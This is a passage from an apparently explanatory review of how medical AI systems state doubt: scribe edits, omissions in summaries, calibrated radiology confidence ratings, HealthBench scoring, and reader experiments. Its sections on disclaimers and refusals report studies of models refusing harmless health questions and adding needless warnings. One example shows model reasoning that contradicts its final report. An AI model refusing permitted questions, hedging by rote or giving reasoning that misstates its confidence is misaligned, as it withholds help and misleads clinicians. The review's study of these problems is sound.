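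The study also does not report how many hedges clinicians removed by deleting whole sentences. They deleted 216,199 draft sentences and added 165,939 new ones, which contained 77,981 hedges. If the deleted sentences contained many hedges, the finished notes could have fewer hedges than the drafts.

As in the smaller study by Guo and colleagues, it is unclear how many edits were corrections and how many were defensive hedges. In earlier interviews, clinicians described phrases such as "low suspicion" as legal protection. Training a scribe to imitate the final notes could therefore teach it to hedge defensively.

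Edits to one vendor's drafts shifted further towards doubt than edits to the other vendor's. The researchers did not adjust for specialty, so this could equally mean that the first vendor's drafts were too firm or that its customers worked in specialties that hedge more. Dermatologists' edits moved most strongly towards doubt, while those of urologists and endocrinologists moved towards certainty on average.

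### Findings that disappear

A summary can also remove doubt by leaving out the finding. If a report mentions a possible lung nodule and recommends a CT scan, a summary that reads "lung nodule, CT recommended" is too firm, but the patient will probably still have the scan. If the summary omits the nodule, the patient might not have the scan.

A common complaint about summaries of patient records is that they leave out information. Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, studied a tool built into the record system at UC San Diego Health. Before its launch, ten physicians tried it on recent patients' records and commented on 147 summaries. Of their comments, 71 were positive, 46 were about missing information, 20 were about confusing information and five were about invented or wrong information.

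One summary left out that the patient was being assessed for a kidney transplant, although this was in one of the source notes. Another described the narrowing of a heart valve as moderate when the cardiologist had called it severe. This error changed the severity rather than the certainty, but it could mislead a doctor in much the same way as a changed hedge.

The tool used the original GPT-4 from March 2023, which could handle only about 8,000 tokens (words or parts of words) at once, including its own output, so sometimes only two notes fit. Some omissions came from this limit, which newer models have largely removed. But Kahl and colleagues point out that the model also left out information from notes it had received, and a larger limit would not necessarily fix that.

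In *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025), 22 senior physicians reviewed summaries of 100 hospital stays in San Francisco without knowing whether a doctor or a model had written them. They liked the two kinds about equally. The model's summaries were more concise but less comprehensive, and averaged 2.9 errors each, compared with 1.8 in the doctors'. The average potential for harm was low for both, at 0.84 for the model's summaries and 0.36 for the doctors' on a scale from 0 to 7.

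The study had no separate error category for certainty, so its counts can't show whether the model preserved the doctors' doubt. The rating form in the scribe pilot by Taylor and colleagues didn't assess certainty separately either.

A Dutch academic hospital got similar results with a tool built into its record system. According to *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, clinicians who compared 292 pairs rated the AI summaries as correct as the doctors' but less complete. Both reviewers trusted the doctor's version in 95.5% of cases and the AI version in 85.3%. They rejected nine of the AI summaries outright.

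Older models had the same weakness in emergency care. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 100 visits and found that they were prone to omit and invent information, though most individual errors had little potential for harm. Kahl and colleagues cite this work as finding a clinically relevant omission in 47% of summaries.

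Doctors also leave out information when they summarise records. Shemtob, Nouri and colleagues (*Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, 2025) had GPT-4 and general practitioners each summarise 70 invented patient records in about 100 words. Reviewers thought GPT-4 was less likely to omit important information, but found much more unnecessary detail in its summaries. They rated the doctors' summaries slightly higher overall, at 7.39 out of 10 against 7.00.

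This is a useful exception, but the conditions favoured the model. Each record covered only ten consultations, so there was far less to leave out than in the record of a long hospital stay. The reviewers could also tell about 90% of the time whether a doctor or the AI had written a summary, so the comparison was hardly blind.

One of GPT-4's few errors in that study was to state a plausible but wrong reason as fact, a kind of over-specification that a search for missing hedges would not find. The summary said that a doctor had increased a patient's diabetes medicine because the disease was getting worse. In fact, the doctor had increased it because the patient tolerated the starting dose, and the repeat blood test had not yet been done.

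Omissions become more common as the source gets longer. For *CARE* (2026), clinicians labelled sentences in several kinds of medical text by whether they were important and whether an AI summary had covered them. In accounts of hospital stays, about 15% of the 1,808 sentences were important but missing from the summary, compared with four of 120 (about 3%) in chest X-ray reports. Invented content was rare in every type of text. This fits the idea that short X-ray reports are a relatively easy test, and that results from them may not apply to a record hundreds of pages long.

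### Automatic checks that ignore omissions

Hospitals cannot have doctors review every summary in this detail, so developers increasingly use another language model to check summaries. That model usually checks whether the source supports each statement in the summary, so it does not check for statements in the source that the summary left out.

*CliniCIRCA* (2026), a study of psychiatric records, shows that a high faithfulness rating can be misleading. All 52 summaries received the top rating, and the judge found only five distorted claims in total. By a separate measure, the summaries left out roughly half of the medical concepts in the source. Many of these may not have belonged in a summary, but the faithfulness rating doesn't show whether they did.

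Developers sometimes deliberately instruct an AI judge to ignore omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reproduces one such prompt, which developers used to evaluate clinical notes in a working product. Under this prompt, information missing from the note is not an error, and the judge must not flag it. The rule is understandable because a note is meant to be shorter than the conversation, and a judge that flagged every missing detail would be useless. The researchers also tested a wording that tells the judge to flag only clinically significant omissions, such as a diagnosis, an allergy or a warning sign.

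A possible diagnosis should count as significant if it would change what the next doctor does. To catch a summary that leaves one out, a judge has to start with the source and look for each uncertain finding in the summary. A judge that starts with the summary could give it full marks even if it omits "possible lung nodule, CT recommended", since everything left in it may be true.

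## Tests of how AI systems state their own doubt

A summariser can copy the doubt in its source, but a model that drafts a report from an X-ray has to work out how much doubt to express. The usual training doesn't teach it to do this. Developers give the model many X-rays with the radiologists' reports, and adjust it to make each next word of the real report as probable as possible. Suppose that, for a certain kind of haze at the base of the lung, radiologists wrote "pneumonia" 70% of the time and "cannot exclude pneumonia" 30% of the time. A well-trained model will learn those proportions, including any hedges that radiologists added out of habit or fear of a lawsuit.

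The model may then hedge about a finding it detects very reliably, because radiologists usually hedge about it, or write firmly about an image unlike any in its training data, because most sentences in reports are firm. A system that also receives the radiologist's name, like the one Huang and colleagues studied, could plausibly write a firm draft for one radiologist and a hedged one for another from the same image.

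### Training a model to rate its own drafts

In *Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2026) make the same objection to models that learn their hedges from reports. Their method, ConRad, adds a separate confidence rating. They had MedGemma, a small medical model from Google, write the findings section of a chest X-ray report and then rate its confidence from 0 to 10. One version rated the whole report and another rated each sentence.

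The ratings improved through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries several outputs and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. For a sentence, let p be the rating divided by 10, and let f be 1 if the radiologist's own report supports the sentence and 0 if it does not. The score is proportional to

f × log p + (1 − f) × log(1 − p).

This formula gives the best average score when the rating matches how often the model is right. If sentences of a certain kind are right 70% of the time, a rating of 7 scores −0.61 on average, while a rating of 9 scores −0.76 and a rating of 5 scores −0.69. For whole reports, the researchers replaced f with GREEN, a score from 0 to 1 that another language model assigns by comparing the draft with the radiologist's report. They trained only the ratings, so that the model would not change its reports to fit its ratings.

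Before training, the model was far too confident. Training cut the calibration error, the average gap between confidence and correctness, from 0.642 to 0.106 for whole reports and from 0.438 to 0.239 for sentences. However, a model can have a low calibration error without giving useful ratings. The average GREEN score was only about 0.25, so rating every report 3 out of 10 would have given an error of about 0.05 without showing which reports to check. The correlation between a report's rating and its GREEN score is more informative, and it rose from 0.14 to 0.43 after training.

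The sentence ratings also put drafts in roughly the right order. The figures in the first three rows of this table come from subtraction, so they are approximate.

| Confidence rating | Sentences | Supported by the radiologist's report |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 1,683 | 28% |
| 6–7 | 2,528 | 40% |
| 8–9 | 2,053 | 56% |
| 10 | 53 | 64% |

Even at the highest rating, more than a third of the sentences had no support. Deleting the low-rated sentences would be a poor solution because many were correct. When the researchers kept only sentences rated 10, the GREEN score fell from 0.262 to 0.097. They recommend flagging low-rated sentences for a radiologist to review.

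Nobody checked these ratings against the patients' true diagnoses. If the model spotted a small effusion that the radiologist had missed, its sentence about the effusion would count as wrong. Three raters also judged 50 of the reports, and the correlation with their average judgment rose from 0.07 before training to 0.27 after. The paper calls this "well aligned", which seems generous, and the raters' judgments are still expert opinion about a draft. A better test would compare the ratings with CT scans from the same day, as Wang and colleagues did for radiologists' phrases.

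The ratings could also confuse readers. A draft might include the sentence "There may be a small effusion" with a confidence of 9. The 9 is the model's estimate of how likely the radiologist's report is to support the sentence, but a referring clinician could easily take it as a 90% chance of fluid.

### Turning tentative wording into probabilities

Rabaey, Moon and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Clinical Uncertainty in Radiology Reports*, gave each of 2,066 tentative statements from chest X-ray reports its own probability. Models learn from such reports, but existing datasets usually label a finding as present, absent or uncertain, which puts "most likely pneumonia" and "pneumonia is less likely" in the same category.

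One study ranked 42 common hedging phrases using TrueSkill, a system from online gaming that estimates players' ability from the results of their matches. Four language models each compared every pair of phrases ten times, in different example sentences, and chose the sentence that sounded more certain that a finding was present. Each model made 8,610 comparisons. The resulting ranking ran from "most likely" at the top to "less likely" at the bottom.

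Each of the 2,066 statements was then added to the ranking and compared with phrases of similar strength until its rank stopped changing, or for at most 100 rounds. The comparisons used the whole sentence, because "probably pneumonia given patient history" may not mean quite the same as "probably pneumonia". This cost about 4.5 cents per statement.

Finally, the researchers converted the ranking into probabilities. Two radiologists read ten sentences for each of the two extreme phrases and put "most likely" at 84% and "less likely" at 17%, on average. The researchers drew an S-shaped curve through those two points and used it to estimate the rest. The average probability across statements was 46%. Tentative wording appeared in 49% of mentions of pneumonia, compared with 1% for pneumothorax.

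Six doctors, two of them radiologists, agreed with the ranking on 78% of 50 pairs of phrases. But nobody compared the probabilities with diagnoses, or even with a second report. A probability of 46% therefore describes how likely the wording makes the disease sound, and patients with such statements in their reports might have it much more or less often. The radiologists supplied only the probabilities at the two ends, so those in between also depend on the shape of the curve.

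The comparisons also hid the name of the disease, which kept the models from inferring how common it was. But doctors seem to interpret the same words differently for heart failure and for cancer. A drafting model trained on these probabilities would learn finer distinctions in radiologists' doubt, but it would still not learn to represent its own doubt.

The same project filled in findings that radiologists had left out. If a report mentioned possible heart failure, the software added its usual signs and gave each one the same probability as the diagnosis. Suppose heart failure has a 60% probability and an enlarged heart accompanies it 80% of the time. Heart failure then accounts for a 48% chance of an enlarged heart, and other causes would have to add 12 percentage points for the assigned 60% to be right. The software added a third as many findings as there were originally, so a model trained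 on them might learn to report signs that nobody saw.

### A hedge that triggers a second look

A radiologist who is unsure about part of an image looks at it again. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *UR2-MLLM*, built a drafting model that imitates this. They first trained it to link hedged phrases to the parts of the chest the phrases described. They then gave it about 2,000 examples of written reasoning in which a hedge led to a closer look at one region. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to reward both accurate reports and second looks at regions that matched what the model went on to write.

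Many of the hedges in the reasoning examples were artificial. The researchers added a hedge when a sentence mentioned a region that they wanted the model to re-examine. In a case that the paper presents as a success, the model writes of "mild cardiomegaly, which may indicate an enlarged heart", although cardiomegaly is the medical word for an enlarged heart. The hedge is there to make the model look again, not to express doubt.

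In the same case, the model's reasoning mentions a small mass in the left side of the chest. After a second look, it includes a statement that the region is not consistent with a tumour, and then one that the finding raises concern for lung cancer. The model's final report mentions neither the mass nor the concern about cancer, and the radiologist's report has no mass. The model's report was therefore right, but its reasoning would have misled a doctor who read it to judge the model's confidence.

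The paper treats 35% of 3,858 test cases as needing a second look. After reinforcement learning, the model took a second look in 51.6% of all cases, including 64.3% of those that needed one. These figures imply that about 44% of its second looks were in cases that needed one, compared with 35% if it had chosen at random. Before reinforcement learning, it did no better than chance, so the training seems to have improved its choice of cases only slightly.

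Its reports were 78.7% accurate on a standard list of findings, slightly better than the 76.9% of the closest earlier system. As with ConRad, the main test was agreement with radiologists' reports. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that hedging words are a coarse signal of uncertainty and suggest using radiologists' confidence ratings or calibrated probabilities instead.

### Keeping other diagnoses open

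Models that answer medical questions need to express doubt about more than one finding at a time. Early in a case, a doctor lists the diseases that could explain the symptoms, called a differential diagnosis, and narrows the list as results arrive. *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 29 written cases from a medical reference work. The models received each case in stages, with questions about the differential, tests, final diagnosis and treatment.

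The models did much better at the end of a case than at the beginning. According to Mass General Brigham, where some of the researchers work, all the models reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time when they had all the information. But many failed over 80% of the questions about the differential diagnosis.

The second figure exaggerates the gap because an answer failed unless it included every correct option and no incorrect ones. A model that judged each of eight options correctly 82% of the time would get all eight right only about 20% of the time. On another measure in the study, which apparently gave partial credit, final diagnoses scored only about 21 percentage points higher than differentials. Differential questions are also harder because they are asked before the test results arrive.

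Rao and colleagues conclude that models "collapse prematurely onto single answers", which would be over-specification. They may well be right, but a model that listed one disease too many, an error closer to over-hedging, would have failed the same question, and the published failure rates don't separate the two. The study also left the models' optional reasoning settings off and did not test any doctors for comparison.

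Other research has found nearly the opposite. *Performance of Large Language Models Across Diagnostic Tasks*, a review of studies on diseases of the mouth and jaw, found that models often included the right diagnosis among their top three or five without putting it first, which leaves the question open, perhaps for too long. In *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation*, a study of poisoning cases, the model DeepSeek got near-perfect marks for its lists of possible diagnoses, but doctors were better at settling on the current diagnosis.

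Newer models still fall short in some areas. In *KlinikeBench* (2026), a test of 333 cases published in September, GPT-6 Astra made the correct diagnosis in 87.4% of cases and scored 88.0% for asking the questions that a doctor must ask. But it took all the necessary clinical actions in only 39.3% of cases, and got all three parts right in 24.3%. Its main weakness here was deciding what to do. If it had been settling on an answer too early, it would probably have asked too few questions.

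Developers can also prompt a model to ask more clarifying questions. Managed Healthcare Executive's *Overcoming the overconfidence problem* (2026) describes a framework called BODHI, which raised the rate at which one model asked an appropriate clarifying question from under 8% to 97%. The researchers have tested it only on written cases. A rate of 97% is excellent if nearly every case lacked something important, but if the doctor has already supplied the relevant facts, another question delays the answer just as a needless hedge does.

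### How HealthBench scores doubt

OpenAI's HealthBench is a set of 5,000 health conversations for testing models. For each conversation, physicians wrote criteria worth between −10 and +10 points each. A model's score is its total divided by the sum of the positive points available, and a negative result counts as zero. Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025) give an example in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, from a test of their own company's medical assistant. A doctor asked about a patient with haemophilia whose blood pressure was still falling. The assistant's answer earned 7 points for mentioning fluids but lost 10 for not telling the doctor to call for help. Its total was −3 out of a possible 25, so it scored zero.

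One of the seven themes in HealthBench is responding under uncertainty. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) explains that physicians also agreed on a label for the kind of doubt in a conversation. Doubt is reducible if the user left out a fact or phrased the question ambiguously, and irreducible if medicine has no clear answer. Conversations with the third label, no uncertainty, can be used to test for needless hedging. If a correct answer earns 10 points and an unnecessary warning loses 4, a model that gives both would score 60%.

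Physicians agree fairly well about how answers should handle doubt, disagreeing in 19.2% of cases, the lowest rate of the seven themes. The rate was 30.0% for whether a model should ask for more context. Borgohain and Mariathas found that reducible doubt, which more information could resolve, more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while irreducible doubt made no difference. It therefore seems possible to grade hedges about open medical questions, provided the question is clear.

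The scoring may still reward hedges that aren't much use. In another example from Ravichandran and colleagues, a user demanded a definite answer about the cause of a headache and refused to give more information. The assistant replied that it could not make a diagnosis, listed common causes and recommended seeing a professional. It got full marks, with 5 points for hedging and 5 for the recommendation. A better answer would also name the signs that a headache is an emergency, such as a sudden, very severe onset, but neither criterion required this.

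The latest scores are for HealthBench Professional, a harder version of HealthBench based on clinicians' work. OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports scores of 63.4% for GPT-6 Astra, 60.9% for Claude Fable 5 and 52.1% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. OpenAI ran the tests of the Claude models itself. Physicians with unlimited time and internet access had scored 43.7, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. Doctors may know the answers but write fewer of the details and caveats that earn points.

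OpenAI adjusts these scores for length. LLMReference's *HealthBench*, a page that tracks results on the original version, explains that this reduces the advantage of wordy answers, so it should also discourage boilerplate warnings to some extent. But the announcement gives only overall scores, and a model could reach 63.4% whether it hedges too much, too little or about the right amount.

### Counting warnings and disclaimers

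Researchers have counted general warnings more often than needless hedges. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025) found that 26.3% of answers to medical questions included a medical disclaimer in 2022, compared with 0.97% in 2025. For interpretations of medical images, the share fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The paper describes the decline as concerning and recommends making disclaimers compulsory.

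*Curbside Chatbots* (November 2026) suggests that the standard warning is now advice to see a professional. The study covers 35,055 answers from 41 models to questions about mental health, and 85% of the answers gave this advice. Only 11% stated that the model was not qualified to give medical advice, and 21 of the models included such a statement less than 2% of the time.

That advice can be sensible for a patient in distress, so the 85% figure doesn't measure over-hedging. The rate for clinicians is more informative. The models still recommended consulting a professional in 66% of answers to clinicians, compared with 95% for patients and caregivers. Some of these answers may have suggested a useful referral, for example from a family doctor to a psychiatrist. Others probably told clinicians to consult a professional like themselves.

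Refusing to answer is the most extreme form of caution. *CLINIC* (2025) measures how often models refuse harmless questions because of alarming phrases such as "kill cancer cells". Small open models such as Llama 3.2 3B were among those that refused most often. *The Pitfalls of Over-Alignment* (2025) argues that excessive caution about health can itself be dangerous, though its test of popular models was small and qualitative. Neither approach would detect a model that answers every question but adds so many caveats that the answer is hard to find.

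An answer can include a warning and still be unsafe. In *MedPRESS* (2026), users pressed models to accept unsafe medical beliefs. Many unsafe answers mentioned risks or recommended professional care but still explained how to go ahead. A checker that looked only for cautious language could have passed them.

To measure over-hedging directly, researchers could ask each model two sets of questions, one with settled answers and one without, and compare how often it hedges. A good model would hedge rarely on the first set and often on the second. Both sets are needed because a model that hedged on 80% of each would seem appropriately careful if tested only on the unsettled questions.

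### What OpenAI asks of its models

Developers have their own reasons to add warnings. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 edition, since updated), its published rules for how models should behave, lists three goals: helping users and developers, avoiding serious harm, and protecting OpenAI from "legal and reputational harm". The third goal creates the same temptation that radiologists face, because a warning that does little for the patient might still protect the company.

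A developer who wants an AI system to be helpful and avoid harm must still decide how much it should hedge. A needless warning makes an answer less helpful, but the developer could defend it as a way to avoid harm.

The rules do not ban medical answers. In late 2025, OpenAI denied rumours that ChatGPT could no longer give medical or legal advice, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's behavior on medical and legal topics stays the same*. Karan Singhal, who leads the company's work on medical AI, said ChatGPT was never a replacement for expert advice but could help people understand medical topics.

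### A blanket disclaimer or doubt about one finding

Suppose a model drafts a report on a chest X-ray and can't distinguish whether a faint line is the edge of a small pneumothorax or a fold of skin. The report could read, "No pneumothorax. This AI-generated report may contain errors." Or it could read, "Possible small pneumothorax at the top of the left lung, but a skin fold could look the same. A repeat X-ray in a different position may help." If the patient is about to go on a ventilator, which can make a pneumothorax much worse, only the second version gives the doctor a reason to check first.

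*A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) grades how answers express doubt, from 1 to 5. A generic "please consult a doctor" gets 2. An answer that names the source of the doubt, such as a missing X-ray, gets 3. To get 5, an answer must separate what is established from what is probable, possible or unresolved, and suggest a proportionate next step where there is one.

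Expressing doubt about specific findings can help a radiologist choose which drafts to recheck. In an invented example, ten of 100 drafts contain a serious error. A disclaimer on every draft doesn't show which ones are more likely to be wrong, so a radiologist with time to recheck 20 would find about two errors. If the model instead expresses doubt about a particular finding in 20 drafts, and seven of the errors are in those drafts, the radiologist would find seven by rechecking those 20.

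Current systems may fall well short of this. In the ConRad test, 27% of the sentences had a confidence rating of 5 or lower. By the approximate figures above, a radiologist who checked only those sentences would have found about 33% of the unsupported ones, compared with 27% from checking the same number at random.

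## Experiments on how readers respond when AI states doubt

Even a well-placed hedge helps only if the reader responds to it sensibly. To test this, researchers show people AI answers with different levels of stated doubt. They can measure how much people say they trust the AI, how often they agree with it, and how often they decide correctly. These outcomes can move in different directions. Whether agreeing with the AI less often improves or worsens people's decisions depends on whether the AI is usually wrong or usually right.

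### "I'm not sure, but"

In September 2023, Kim, Liao and colleagues gave 404 people in the US eight yes-or-no medical questions that few lay people could answer (*I'm Not Sure, But*, 2024). Everyone could search the internet, and three of the four groups also saw answers from an AI search engine. The AI answers to four of the questions were wrong. For two of these three groups, a randomly chosen half of the AI answers began with a hedge. The table gives the researchers' model estimates.

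| Group | Willingness to use the AI (1–5) | Agreed with the AI's answer | Correct | Minutes per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 3.25 | 80.9% | 63.9% | 2.13 |
| AI with "I'm not sure, but" | 2.91 | 74.8% | 72.8% | 2.10 |
| AI with "It's not clear, but" | 3.36 | 77.6% | 67.9% | 2.03 |
| No AI | not asked | 58.4% | 74.2% | 1.57 |

First-person hedges significantly reduced readers' agreement with the AI and their willingness to use it, and significantly increased their accuracy, compared with no hedges. Impersonal hedges had no significant effect on any of the three. People without the AI did at least as well as any other group, but this system was wrong half the time, and a more accurate one would probably have helped.

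The hedges more likely improved accuracy by making people check the answers than by making them agree less often with everything. The hedges were placed at random, so they carried no information about which answers were wrong. If people had agreed less often with everything, they would have rejected as many right answers as wrong ones, and their accuracy would have stayed the same. In the first-person group, 34% reported doing their own internet search when the answer had a hedge, compared with 23% when it did not. People in that group also took about 11 seconds longer on hedged answers, which could be due to chance. Those in the impersonal group took 23 seconds longer, which probably wasn't.

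The extra caution seems to have spread to answers without hedges. The first-person group got 73.6% of those questions right, compared with 63.9% for people who never saw a hedge. This group may also have been more careful to begin with, since the researchers excluded 38% of the responses they collected.

Hedges did not fully protect people from wrong answers. When the AI was wrong and used the first-person hedge, people answered correctly 52% of the time, versus 65% for people without AI. A few participants thought the system hedged to avoid blame, or because its makers had restricted it from giving medical advice. A reader who sees a hedge as defensive has little reason to check that particular answer.

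### What readers infer from the wording

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 US adults to judge how likely AI answers to exam and trivia questions were to be correct. Participants saw the model's explanation but not its internal probability for the answer. Given one right and one wrong answer, they rated the right one higher only about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The models' internal probabilities were higher for the right answer 75–78% of the time. These probabilities therefore contained useful information about the models' reliability that their ordinary wording did not convey.

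The researchers then had the models write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", and people's ratings closely followed the wording. Longer explanations also raised the ratings but did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. A long, fluent justification could therefore partly offset the effect of a hedge.

To estimate the effect of well-matched hedges, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the ratings where the wording fit the model's internal probability. In this subset, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But this was a simulation using data from people who had also seen mismatched hedges. No participant used a system that hedged only when it was unsure, and people might respond more strongly to hedges once they learned that the hedges were informative.

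Better judgments about the AI may not lead to better decisions. When participants answered the exam questions themselves with GPT-3.5's help, they got 51% right, about the same as the model's 52%. They had little knowledge to add to the model's. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, cite an earlier experiment by Zhang and others with a similar result. People accepted high-confidence advice more often than low-confidence advice, but their decisions did not improve because they did poorly on the same cases as the AI. Doctors are often better placed than these participants because they can open the original report or examine the patient.

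Strong hedges can make people ignore an answer almost completely. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% of the time with "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% of the time with "I am certain it's". These percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 responses per phrase, so small differences mean little. But a reader who disregards a finding because it says "maybe" could miss a disease with a 30% probability, well above many thresholds for testing or treatment.

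Mild hedges may make an AI system more persuasive. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) found that messages expressing medium confidence changed people's beliefs more than messages expressing low or high confidence. A moderate tone may make the system sound thoughtful, which could lead readers to believe it even when it is wrong.

### Where the hedges go

In this invented example, an AI system answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 70 right. Readers follow 80% of its unhedged answers and 40% of its hedged ones. When they don't follow an answer, they choose the opposite one.

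| Answers with a hedge | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56 of 70 | 24 of 30 | 62 |
| All 100 | 28 of 70 | 12 of 30 | 46 |
| 30 at random (21 right, 9 wrong) | about 48 of 70 | about 20 of 30 | about 57 |
| 20 wrong and 10 right | 52 of 70 | 16 of 30 | 66 |
| All 30 wrong ones | 56 of 70 | 12 of 30 | 74 |

Hedging every answer halves readers' reliance on right and wrong answers alike. This leads to 16 fewer correct decisions, because there are more right answers than wrong ones to reject. Hedging mainly the wrong answers leads to four more correct decisions, even though a third of the hedges are on right answers.

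Hedges generally improve the total here only if more than half of the hedged answers are wrong. This break-even point, like the action threshold, is lower when following a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one.

The example leaves out the possibility that readers check hedged answers. If they checked a reliable source instead of switching to the opposite answer, even hedging everything could improve decisions, as random hedges apparently did for Kim's participants. Checking would take time, though, and a doctor who had to check every summary might as well read the originals.

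Poelitz and colleagues tested how the placement of hedges affected 210 UK adults, using a puzzle instead of medical questions. In the puzzle, a person who cannot see the board tells an AI system which piece to place. Participants read recorded exchanges and decided whether to accept the AI's latest move. The AI had chosen the right piece 36% of the time. The last column is approximate because it combines that figure with the acceptance rates.

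| What participants saw | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's original message | 79% | 78% | 43% |
| Message and a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% | 56% |
| Description, with hedges only on wrong moves | 74% | 36% | 67% |
| Description, with hedges where the AI was unsure | 60% | 50% | 54% |
| Original message and a view of the board | 65% | 30% | 68% |

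Well-placed hedges helped people about as much as seeing the board. But the researchers used the correct answers to place them, which a real system could not do. When they used the AI's own estimates of its doubt instead, the benefit disappeared. Of the 42 moves hedged this way, 29 (69%) were wrong, but 64% of all moves were wrong, so random hedges would have marked wrong moves nearly as often. When one of these hedges was attached to a correct move, acceptance dropped from 87% to 49%.

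People also accepted 62% of the wrong moves that the AI's own estimates did not flag, compared with 56% when there were no hedges. This difference could be due to chance. If it is real, readers may take the absence of a hedge as reassurance, so hedging only some errors would make the others more dangerous.

The precise description reduced acceptance of wrong moves by 21 percentage points, and adding well-placed hedges reduced it by another 21. With the precise description, the AI sounded just as confident, but people could see that "the blue spiral" was not the piece they had asked for. Medical summaries might benefit similarly from stating exactly which finding came from which report, since a doctor who knows the patient could then spot a mistake that the system had not flagged.

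### Doubt about individual words and steps

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) compared more detailed ways of showing doubt. Its 192 US participants had degrees but no medical jobs, and answered eight medical questions with help from an AI that was wrong on four. One group saw no sign of doubt. The others saw a single score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or shading on individual words.

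Accuracy was between 62% and 66% in every group, and neither accuracy nor time differed significantly between groups. Shading the words increased agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%, perhaps because most words looked certain. Scores for each step did not change agreement, but people who saw them opened a link to check on 32% of questions, compared with 56% without them.

Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the step-by-step display was clear enough for people to judge the answer without outside help. They may be right, since checking less did not noticeably reduce people's accuracy. But a detailed display of doubt can also make readers think someone has already checked the answer. The scores came from a small model, GPT-4o mini, and such scores are often overconfident, so a better-calibrated system might have produced different results.

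### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Several experiments with doctors varied whether the AI's advice was right, but not how firmly it was worded. They give an idea of how much harm a well-placed hedge could prevent. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes one by Dratsch and others in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggested BI-RADS categories. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

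Inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category for 79.7% of mammograms when the AI's suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists chose correctly for 82.3% and 45.5%, respectively. The gap was smaller in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, where clinicians diagnosing autism were right 62.5% of the time with correct advice and 40.0% with incorrect advice.

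Experience also helped in another imaging study. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) on brain scans, some of which the AI had wrongly marked. Inexperienced readers rated the wrongly marked scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only seven with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 readings both times. There were probably only three readers at each level of experience, so individual differences could explain much of this. The result also suggests that an overconfident AI can lead radiologists to hedge more, because one who would have written "normal" may now write "possible aneurysm".

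*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a broader review, found 13 studies that separated right from wrong advice. Wrong advice often reduced performance, and experts were less likely to follow it.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians each answered 16 questions, saw an AI answer with cited sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could then change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. No group reconsidered without the AI, so some of that gain may have come from taking a second look.

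Physicians who started with a wrong answer switched to the AI's correct one 64% of the time. In 48 cases, the physician started with the right answer and the AI was wrong. Physicians gave up their correct answer in 15 of the 23 cases where they thought at least one citation supported the AI, and in 2 of the 25 where they thought none did.

A citation makes an answer look more certain without changing its wording, so these results suggest that a hedge next to a convincing citation might not be enough. However, Chanda and colleagues did not randomise how good the citations looked. A physician who already found the answer plausible may have judged its sources more generously, which would exaggerate the effect of the citations.

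Doctors can also rely on AI too little. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, dermatologists who were wrong failed to switch to correct AI advice in 1,245 of 1,384 cases (90%). When they were right and the AI was wrong, they changed their answer in only 82 of 569 cases (14%). Adding more hedges to that system would probably have made their final answers worse, unless nearly all the hedges were on wrong AI advice.

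Some experiments may miss harm because they score only the diagnosis. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, breast-imaging residents saw misleading AI estimates of a patient's risk. In 19.4% of the cases where they still chose the correct BI-RADS category, they changed the patient's management to follow the AI. A wrong probability can therefore affect management even when the doctor has read the image correctly, which is a reason to be careful about replacing vague words with a model's numbers.

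### Doctors who see the AI's confidence

*Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis* comes closer to testing stated doubt directly. Nine physicians reviewed outlines that an AI system had drawn on MRI scans, with and without a display of its uncertainty. With the display, their average trust score rose from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5, and their review time fell from 45 to 39 seconds per scan.

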